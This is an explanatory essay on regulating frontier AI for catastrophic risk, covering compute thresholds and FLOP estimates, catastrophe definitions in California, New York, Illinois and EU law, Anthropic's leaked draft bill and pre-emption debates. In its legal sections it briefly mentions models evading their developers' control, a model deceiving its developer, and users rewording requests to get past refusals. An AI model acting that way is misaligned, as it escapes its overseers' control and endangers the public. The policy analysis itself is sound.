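# Regulating AI for Catastrophic Risk, and Computing Power as the Means

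## Frontier AI models and the computing power behind them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, each by running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Governments have argued since 2023 over how to regulate these models, and two claims recur in this debate. The first is that AI law should focus on preventing catastrophes (which many laws define as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage) from systems more advanced than those now in use. The second is that governments should do this by regulating compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI.

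People who want to regulate AI for catastrophic risk often also want to do it through computing power, but it is possible to support either without the other. A legislature that fears engineered pandemics, or a loss of human control over AI, can write a law that doesn't mention chips or computing operations. The law might impose duties on any model that tests show to have dangerous capabilities, or on any company that spends more than a set sum on AI research. It might also impose no duties in advance and make developers pay for harm after it occurs. A government can likewise restrict chip sales to protect a domestic industry, or ration electricity to data centres because the grid is short of it, without taking a view on catastrophic risk.

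The claim that AI regulation should focus on catastrophic risk is separate from the claim that it should use training compute to do so, and some researchers accept part of one and little of the other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as the best first filter then available for finding models that might cause large-scale harm. It also argues that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on training compute, and that rules on particular uses should deal with discrimination in hiring or education. Evidence that training compute predicts danger badly would damage the second claim but not the first. The view that regulators should spend their time on fraud and bias in existing systems challenges the first claim, but has no bearing on whether anyone can measure compute.

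### Training, post-training and inference

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. For a language model, the first and traditionally the largest stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous body of text and the computer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors.

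Post-training is what developers do to the model after that. They may fine-tune it on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. Much of the skill users see in current systems therefore comes from post-training.

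Inference is running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A developer pays for a training run once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference each time the model is used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that the cost of inference per person does not shrink as more people use the model. Inference also affects what a model can do. "Reasoning" models work through a problem at length before they answer, and using more computing power at that stage often improves the answer.

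Training and inference overlap. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce many attempts, which are then scored, so a good part of that training is inference.

### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations that a chip or cluster of chips performs each second. Writers often confuse the two, partly because the plural "FLOPs" looks like "FLOPS", another abbreviation for operations per second. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used both quantities, with one reporting threshold for the operations used to train a model and another for the operations per second that a computing cluster could perform.

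Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds) performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a thousand of them perform about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Real training runs fall well short of chips' peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training on H800 chips, a later Nvidia model, reaches only 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, and that reinforcement learning reaches a smaller share.

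Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text that went into it can estimate its pre-training compute without knowing anything about the chips. The standard rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer first multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also counts one multiply-and-add as two FLOP. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule ignores some smaller terms. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the number to enter is the number of parameters used per token.

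Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Ten thousand A100s would take 19 weeks to do this at top speed, or a little over a year at 35 percent of top speed.

The result falls between the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in both the 2023 US executive order (since revoked) and California's SB 53. The table compares these amounts with the highest current estimate for any model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

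| | Operations (FLOP) | Weeks of work for one A100 at top speed |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 for a week | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Lower legal line | 10²⁵ | 53,000 |
| The 400-billion-parameter example | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 190,000 |
| Upper legal line | 10²⁶ | 530,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 5 million |

A developer knows or can work out how much computation it used to train a model, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. Our World in Data republishes estimates from Epoch AI, whose researchers prefer to count operations from a model's design and training data. If they lack those details, they work from the hardware, which requires assuming how much of the chips' capacity was used. If they also lack hardware details, they may compare the model's test scores with those of other models.

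An estimate graded "confident", the best grade, has a 90 percent interval of a factor of three either way. For an estimate graded "speculative", the lowest grade, the factor is about 31. If the example model had a "confident" estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵, its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁶, a range that crosses the upper legal threshold. A regulator with no right to ask the company for the figure would often be unable to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold.

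### What the figure leaves out

Measurements of training compute depend on which operations are counted. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training. Fine-tuning at the time typically took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a rule that included fine-tuning would require them to keep re-measuring. A recital to the EU's AI Act instead counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

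The 1 percent figure is now out of date. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier laws were based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would produce more capable models, while the leading companies were turning to methods such as reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's GPT-5 seemed to support this point, since Epoch AI estimated that it took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

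Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that the next flagship would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that Epoch AI was right. But the estimate combines pre-training and post-training, so it does not show how much of the growth came from each, and Caputo's point about pre-training may still hold.

Even the broadest of these definitions covers only the final run, which produces the named model. Before it, a company runs smaller experiments, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with all spending on research compute at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of roughly $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the much smaller Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final run's share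 of actual operations is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ widely in size and circumstances, and the share was below a quarter at each. A legal threshold on training compute, wherever it is set, therefore leaves out most of what a developer spends on research compute.

According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest leading models, because companies treat the number as a trade secret.

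Anthropic broke with that habit in December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes post-training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The company's largest models may have used more. Still, a model can now be among the most capable of its day and fall below the threshold that some laws use to define a frontier model.

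### The proposals of 2023

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

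The letter's signatories worried about propaganda and job losses as well as the catastrophe of losing control over civilisation. They wanted to ban the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". A limit based on capability is awkward to apply to training, because nobody knows exactly how powerful a system will be until it has been trained. The signatories also wanted regulators to track large pools of computing power. They quoted an earlier OpenAI statement that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and said that point had come.

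In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that systems far beyond human ability would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold" would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start meeting such requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then adopt them. The authority would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and national governments would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

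The three wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to work on systems below the threshold without licences or audits. They judged that the systems of the day posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they feared that applying similar standards to weaker systems would draw attention away from the strongest. This is almost exactly the first claim. It was also convenient for them, because the lighter treatment would have covered the products that OpenAI was then selling. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it does not show that the argument is wrong.

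The second claim is more tentative and appears in a parenthesis. The three cared about capability, and compute was a stand-in that an inspector might be able to observe. They thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making such an authority workable. They did not propose stopping the technology, which they thought would take something like a global surveillance regime and might fail even then. Later that year, other researchers developed the case for early regulation in a white paper on frontier AI, and legislators soon began to write thresholds for the number of computing operations into law.

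### Three ways to regulate compute

Proposals to regulate compute ask for quite different things, and the 400-billion-parameter model shows how far apart they are.

- **Compute threshold:** an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, so that with a line at 10²⁵ FLOP the developer would have to notify a regulator or test the model for dangerous abilities, and could still train it.
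- **Access controls:** rules on who may buy advanced AI chips or rent them through the cloud, which would determine whether the developer could obtain its ten thousand chips in the first place.
- **Compute cap:** a limit on how much compute anyone may use, in total, for one training run or for one purpose, so that a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run would forbid this model however careful its developer was.

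In everyday usage, people blur the difference between a threshold and a cap. Even Heim and Koessler introduce thresholds as "limits" on training compute, although a company breaks no rule by exceeding the threshold in either of the laws they examine.

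## What counts as a catastrophe, and which harms are left out

A law aimed at catastrophes has to define them, and the definition determines which dangers a developer must plan for. Three American states have adopted nearly identical wording. California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act originally used different terms, but on 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that aligned some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. Illinois was third with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions closely follow those of the other two.

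The European Union regulates "systemic risk", a much broader concept. In October 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Washington that used the states' figures for a different purpose.

### More than 50 people or a billion dollars

Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

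- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A model can "materially contribute" to a catastrophe without being its sole cause. A terrorist who releases a virus is the obvious cause of the deaths, but the developer still has a catastrophic risk to manage if its model could give the terrorist expert help.

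SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk that would otherwise qualify. It excludes risks from information a model provides if the public could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's model would have given the same one. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, which covers most military and intelligence use. The third exclusion is for harm done in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and it mostly repeats the causation rule.

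The New York State Senate's (2026) amending bill sets the same harm threshold, causes, single-incident rule and exclusions, almost word for word, as does the version of SB 315 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The states differ more in the duties they impose. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

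Nobody seems to have derived the figure of 50 from anything. An earlier draft of SB 53, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York's original bill also used 100, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, and called harm on that scale "critical harm". The legislative findings that open the Californian and New York texts give no reason for the casualty figure or the billion-dollar figure.

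The floor matters less than it might appear to, because under these laws it only determines which risks belong in the framework that a large developer must publish. That framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds it has chosen for itself. Ordinary criminal and liability law still applies to harms below the floor.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

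The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold for harm. Under *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The impact can come from how widely the models are used, or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health and safety, security, basic rights or "the society as a whole". The examples in *Recital 110* include major accidents, weapons, disinformation, harmful bias, and a chain reaction that affects an entire city.

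Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a list that includes discrimination, concentration of power, and risks to privacy and democratic processes. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, by Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026), treats the code as narrowing systemic risk to the four named risks, which fairly describes the code's emphasis but overstates how narrow its text is.

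The word "specific" limits which risks are covered. Recruitment software that rejects older applicants may use a small, ordinary model, so its bias is not a risk specific to frontier models, and the EU addresses it in other parts of the AI Act.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would have used a harm threshold to determine when the government could stop developers, whereas the American state laws use one to determine what developers must write about. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October 2026. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) lists the permitted causes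 as a biological weapon, an AI going beyond human control, or a cyberattack. California's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Commerce Department would have had to prove its case before a federal judge in Washington, and no other department or agency could have suspended a model's development or use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

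| | Size of harm | Causes | Incident and causation | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | A single incident to which the model materially contributes | Information available elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm that other software caused |
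| EU AI Act and code | No figure; "significant impact" on the EU market | Four named risks, and others the developer identifies | No single-incident rule; effects can spread at scale | Risks not specific to the most capable models |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Same figures as the states | Biological weapon; escape from control; cyberattack | A foreseeable and imminent risk | Any risk that is not yet imminent |

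The word "imminent" probably narrows the definition more than the numbers do. A new model that could help a novice make a pathogen is dangerous from the day of its release, but an official may have no evidence that any particular person is about to use it that way. If a judge read "imminent" strictly, the government would have to wait for evidence of a plot. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law. Recent history gives him some support, because the government had already restricted a model without first having to show a court that 50 people were in imminent danger. According to the legal research group LawAI, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from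 the public.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 7 December that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that he had not read the text and that some congressional offices had asked for it.

### Three hard cases

A cyberattack by an AI system that cost its victims $900 million and injured nobody would not count as a catastrophe in any of the three states. (SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, set a floor of $500 million for attacks on critical infrastructure.) Any numerical floor produces absurd pairs of cases on either side of it. TechSpot mocked this kind of floor, observing that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be fine. But the states' floor applies to risks that developers assess in advance. A model that can do $900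 million of damage can very likely do $1 billion, so its developer should have included the danger in its framework anyway.

The floor has more effect after the attack. The state laws require a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its parameters, that causes a death or bodily injury, so a single injured person is enough in those cases. Purely financial losses have no such lower threshold, so a developer might never have to report a loss of $900 million unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk.

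The condition about human oversight leaves a larger gap. If a criminal gang uses a model to plan an attack and supervises it at every step, the attack doesn't meet the cyberattack clause, whether it causes $900 million or $9 billion in damage. It would qualify only if the model also escaped someone's control. The drafters hardly covered human misuse for hacking, though they covered it thoroughly for weapons. This is odd, since the findings in SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking as a concern.

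The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm, regardless of the amount of damage. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of their model's involvement, and two days if the result is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

If ten linked incidents killed 20 people each, the total of 200 deaths would be four times the American threshold, but no single incident would reach it. The outcome in the three states would depend on what counts as one incident, a term that SB 53 does not define on its own. A court might well treat ten attacks that one group planned together as a single incident. It would be less likely to do so for ten strangers who had each discovered the same way around a model's safeguards, even though they had all exploited a single flaw.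 Serious injuries also count towards the 50, so an attack with 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would qualify on its own. The European code's threshold is again much lower. A developer must report even a single death to which its model indirectly led within ten days, and may combine several similar incidents in one report.

In the third case, governments, banks and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better, until people can no longer take those decisions back in practice. There is no attack, no one dies in an incident, and no property is damaged. No model evades control either, since its users have asked it to do everything it does. The case meets none of the elements of the American definition, and Anthropic's draft also leaves it out because nothing is ever imminent.

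The European definition could cover this harm through effects on "society as a whole", and the code treats being hard to reverse as one sign of a systemic risk. But the loss-of-control risk that the code names is about people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a *model*. That description poorly fits institutions that could switch off their systems but depend on them too heavily to do so. A developer would have to identify the danger for itself from the longer list, and has little commercial reason to do so.

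### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks, which is the difference between the third case and the other two. A decisive risk leads to existential catastrophe through an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically the actions of a superintelligent system that humans can't control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions. Manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic shocks and the erosion of trust and rights weaken a society and aggravate one another, until a further shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

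The legal definitions fit this scale poorly. An event that kills 51 people is a catastrophe under California's definition but far from an existential one. Still, the single-incident rule follows the decisive pattern, because it requires one event that a model helped cause. Accumulative risk consists of events that are each too small to qualify, so a single-incident rule excludes it whatever threshold the statute sets.

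There are still decent reasons for the rule. A legislature that imposes duties on one company needs a harm that it can trace to that company's product. In the accumulative account, a hundred firms, their customers and several governments all contribute a little, and no test on a single model would show how much. The idea may also be too broad, since nearly any social problem that AI makes worse could be a step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't provide a way to measure which accumulations are dangerous and which ones societies absorb. Competition, privacy and labour law may be better suited than a frontier law to dealing with the individual problems.

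If she is right, though, mass surveillance is both a present harm and an existential risk, and it is a mistake to treat the two as competing concerns.

Some legislators have started to widen the definition in another way. On 7 December 2026 the Californian assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, the bill would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The definition would then include a process as well as injuries and losses, which would let California act on one gradual danger before anyone is hurt. The addition concerns what happens inside AI laboratories, so the definition would still leave out the handover in banks and ministries.

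### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

SB 53 focuses on catastrophe over "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Discrimination in hiring, lawful police surveillance and the loss of a million jobs would fall outside the bill's definition of catastrophe. Many critics think this focus also disadvantages the people AI already harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this complaint in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), within days of the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training. They objected that the letter dwelt on imagined future systems and passed over companies' current exploitation of workers, taking of data and concentration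 of power.

People who argue that attention to catastrophe takes something away from other harms often don't specify what. It could be the public's concern, legislators' time, or control over which problems reach the agenda, and evidence about one of these is little help in judging the others.

The best evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), a PNAS paper by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others headlines about its benefits, then asked participants how worried they were about various risks.

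The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than existential risks did. So the simplest form of the objection, that frightening people about the distant future makes them stop caring about bias or misinformation, looks wrong.

The experiments can't settle much beyond that. Survey respondents can say they are very concerned about everything, but newspapers have limited front-page space, and legislators, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study, have even less room for competing issues. Reading a few headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for several years of coverage.

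The record is mixed on whether regulating catastrophic risk takes legislative time away from other AI harms. California's privacy regulator won final approval for rules on automated decisions in September 2025, the same month the governor signed SB 53. But an agency wrote those rules and the legislature wrote SB 53, so work on one didn't take time from the other. Illinois is a better test, since its legislature has passed both SB 315 and amendments to the state's Human Rights Act that deal with AI.

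The EU put rules on general-purpose models and rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, into one Act. The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Those on high-risk uses were due a year later, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Late technical standards and complaints about the burden on business explain a good part of the delay, so it is weak evidence that work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on present harms. But it does show that protection against present harms can be postponed even where the law covers them.

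The version about the agenda seems the strongest to me of the three on paper and is the hardest to test.

The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doomsday lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulation while other communities are left out.

Parts of the legal record fit this. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted frontier frameworks voluntarily. The law then made the practice compulsory, with thresholds that the developers choose. Anthropic went further and drafted federal text. Yet the sharpest critics of that text were people who worry about catastrophe. Stanciuc reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supports frontier regulation, said it made him "viscerally angry". Companies can try to steer a debate about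 catastrophe, but they don't control it, and they also lobby on privacy and employment rules.

### One law for building, another for using

Defenders of catastrophe-focused law often reply that the two kinds of harm belong in separate statutes. The Center for Data Innovation distinguishes frontier laws, which apply to those who build the most capable models, from laws on how people use a system, where it places discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data. Its examples of the latter are Colorado's statute on automated decision-making technology, the Illinois Human Rights Act amendments and California's automated-decision rules.

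The Californian rules show why the division makes sense. They apply to businesses that use automated tools to make significant decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. These businesses must notify the people affected and, with exceptions, let them opt out. A landlord's screening tool can treat tenants unfairly whatever the size of its model, and the landlord decides whether to rely on it. But someone who wants a model's help to build a weapon will ignore rules on use, and only the developer can test the model before that person gets hold of it.

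Some harms fit neither layer. If a general-purpose model picks up a bias in training, thousands of employers may end up using it, and none of them can retrain it. The European code therefore lists discriminatory bias among the model tendencies that developers should consider. Job loss is a different problem, because an employer who replaces staff with a well-tested, unbiased system has complied with both sorts of law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* puts job loss in an economic policy framework, separate from the company's proposals on catastrophic risk. The accumulative danger that Kasirzadeh describes could also arise from uses that are each lawful.

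### Pre-emption as a trade

The division also depends on legislators keeping the two layers apart when they bargain. In the United States, Congress can pass a federal statute that overrides, or pre-empts, state law. Technology companies have long wanted one national rule in place of many state ones, so advocates of frontier regulation could offer pre-emption in return for votes for federal safety duties. If that deal also overrode the states' rules on use, attention to catastrophe would leave the victims of present harms with less protection, whatever the public thought about either.

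In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft along these lines that would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In that group's view, people worried about catastrophe were also getting too little in return for pre-emption.

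Anthropic's draft was more careful about which state laws it would override. It would have overridden those on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, and left child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. It would therefore have mainly affected the states' own frontier AI laws, including Illinois's audit requirement. Instead of that audit, the draft would have had evaluators register with the Commerce Department without having to meet any set standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

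An exemption for civil-rights laws might not protect California's automated-decision rules from pre-emption, because they are privacy regulations that work partly through disclosure. Anthropic conceded that its wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Illinois has enacted a law about frontier models, SB 315, that overrides local regulation of AI and reserves the subject to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If that description is right, Illinois cities can no longer make their own rules on hiring software. California's SB 53 overrides only local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so legislators can regulate frontier models without blocking local rules on other harms.

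States can also face pressure over their AI laws without being offered anything in exchange. President Trump ordered his administration to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer them to a Justice Department task force. In March 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported, 50 Republican state lawmakers protested to him about officials who were urging Utah and other states to drop AI bills. The bills addressed both catastrophe, through rules on risks at leading AI laboratories, and present harms, through protections for young people.

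By December 2026 the bargain had lost support in Congress. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three main frontier proposals, including Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws. None of the proposals had become law, so a later Congress could still revive pre-emption.

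## The argument for regulating before the dangerous systems are deployed

The frontier laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all impose duties on developers before any catastrophe has happened. The case for doing so has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms from AI would be too large for anyone to repair.
2. They would come mainly from systems more capable than those in use.
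3. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and then spread fast.
4. Legislatures move slowly compared with AI developers.
5. The prospect of paying damages afterwards deters developers too little.
6. So the rules should exist first, and should bind only the most advanced developers.

Opponents dispute different parts of this argument. Someone who thinks ordinary systems are just as dangerous should want broader rules, while someone who trusts courts or legislatures to respond in time has no reason to want early ones. Much of the disagreement is about how strict the rules should be, which the conclusion doesn't specify.

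### Abilities that nobody planned

The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the best-known case for the premise about unexpected abilities. Its 24 authors, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They thought the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

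They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle. The first was that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes appeared abruptly. The white paper acknowledges that researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but the jumps are not its only evidence. Users also kept finding new abilities in models that were already on sale. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and so did giving it a calculator or a search engine. A test on the day of release can therefore understate what the same model will be able to do a year later.

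Developers also can't fully control what people do with a released model. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Finally, models spread. Training one in 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it cost very little. When Meta gave selected researchers access to LLaMA that February, users posted its parameters on several websites within a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, although later work found that models trained this way don't match the larger model's abilities. Thieves can also steal a model before its release.

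Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulating particular users, such as police forces or hospitals, would not be enough, and that developers must also have some duties, starting during development. They proposed increasingly strict measures. Governments would first help to set safety standards and require developers to register and report. A supervisory authority could then enforce the standards with fines, and a government might eventually require a licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one. The standards would have developers test for dangerous abilities, let outside experts check the results, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and continue monitoring models after release.

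The authors were cautious about licensing, the strictest measure. They thought it would be warranted only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the systems of 2023. Premature rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology, hamper safety research and strengthen the leading companies. The last danger deserves some weight, since several of the authors worked at such companies.

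### What a few months are worth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities spread quickly but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against "nonproliferation", their word for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling, they think such limits will eventually fail, leaving a society that relied on them with no other defence.

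They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Email filters and secure browsers stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whoever designed them. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do, but this is harder if governments restrict the best models.

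In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most capable models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, and concluded that the urgent task was to prepare for everyone having the capability. But they conceded that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time.

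This narrows the dispute to how much a few months would help. They may help a lot with software, since a company that has warning can repair a known flaw in days or weeks. They would probably help less with a pathogen, because a country can't build up vaccine production and laboratory controls that quickly. Neither side rejects the other's tools, and Anderljung and colleagues also wanted DNA companies to screen their orders.

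Resilience requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at this sort of work. The slowness of law is therefore at least as strong an objection to their programme as to frontier regulation. A statute that puts duties on a handful of developers is easier to pass and enforce than one that improves the security of every hospital.

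### Probability, evidence and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how people reason about irreparable harm. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no precise model for calculating the odds. Forecasters' estimates of those odds differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government can't justify restrictions by multiplying such a probability by the size of the harm. They add that a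 liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

This is a good argument against false precision but a weaker reason to do nothing, because nobody can show that the probability is negligible either. The two authors also do not think every large harm is speculative in this sense. They regard the risk of bioweapons as real, and disagree mainly about whether controls on AI are the right response.

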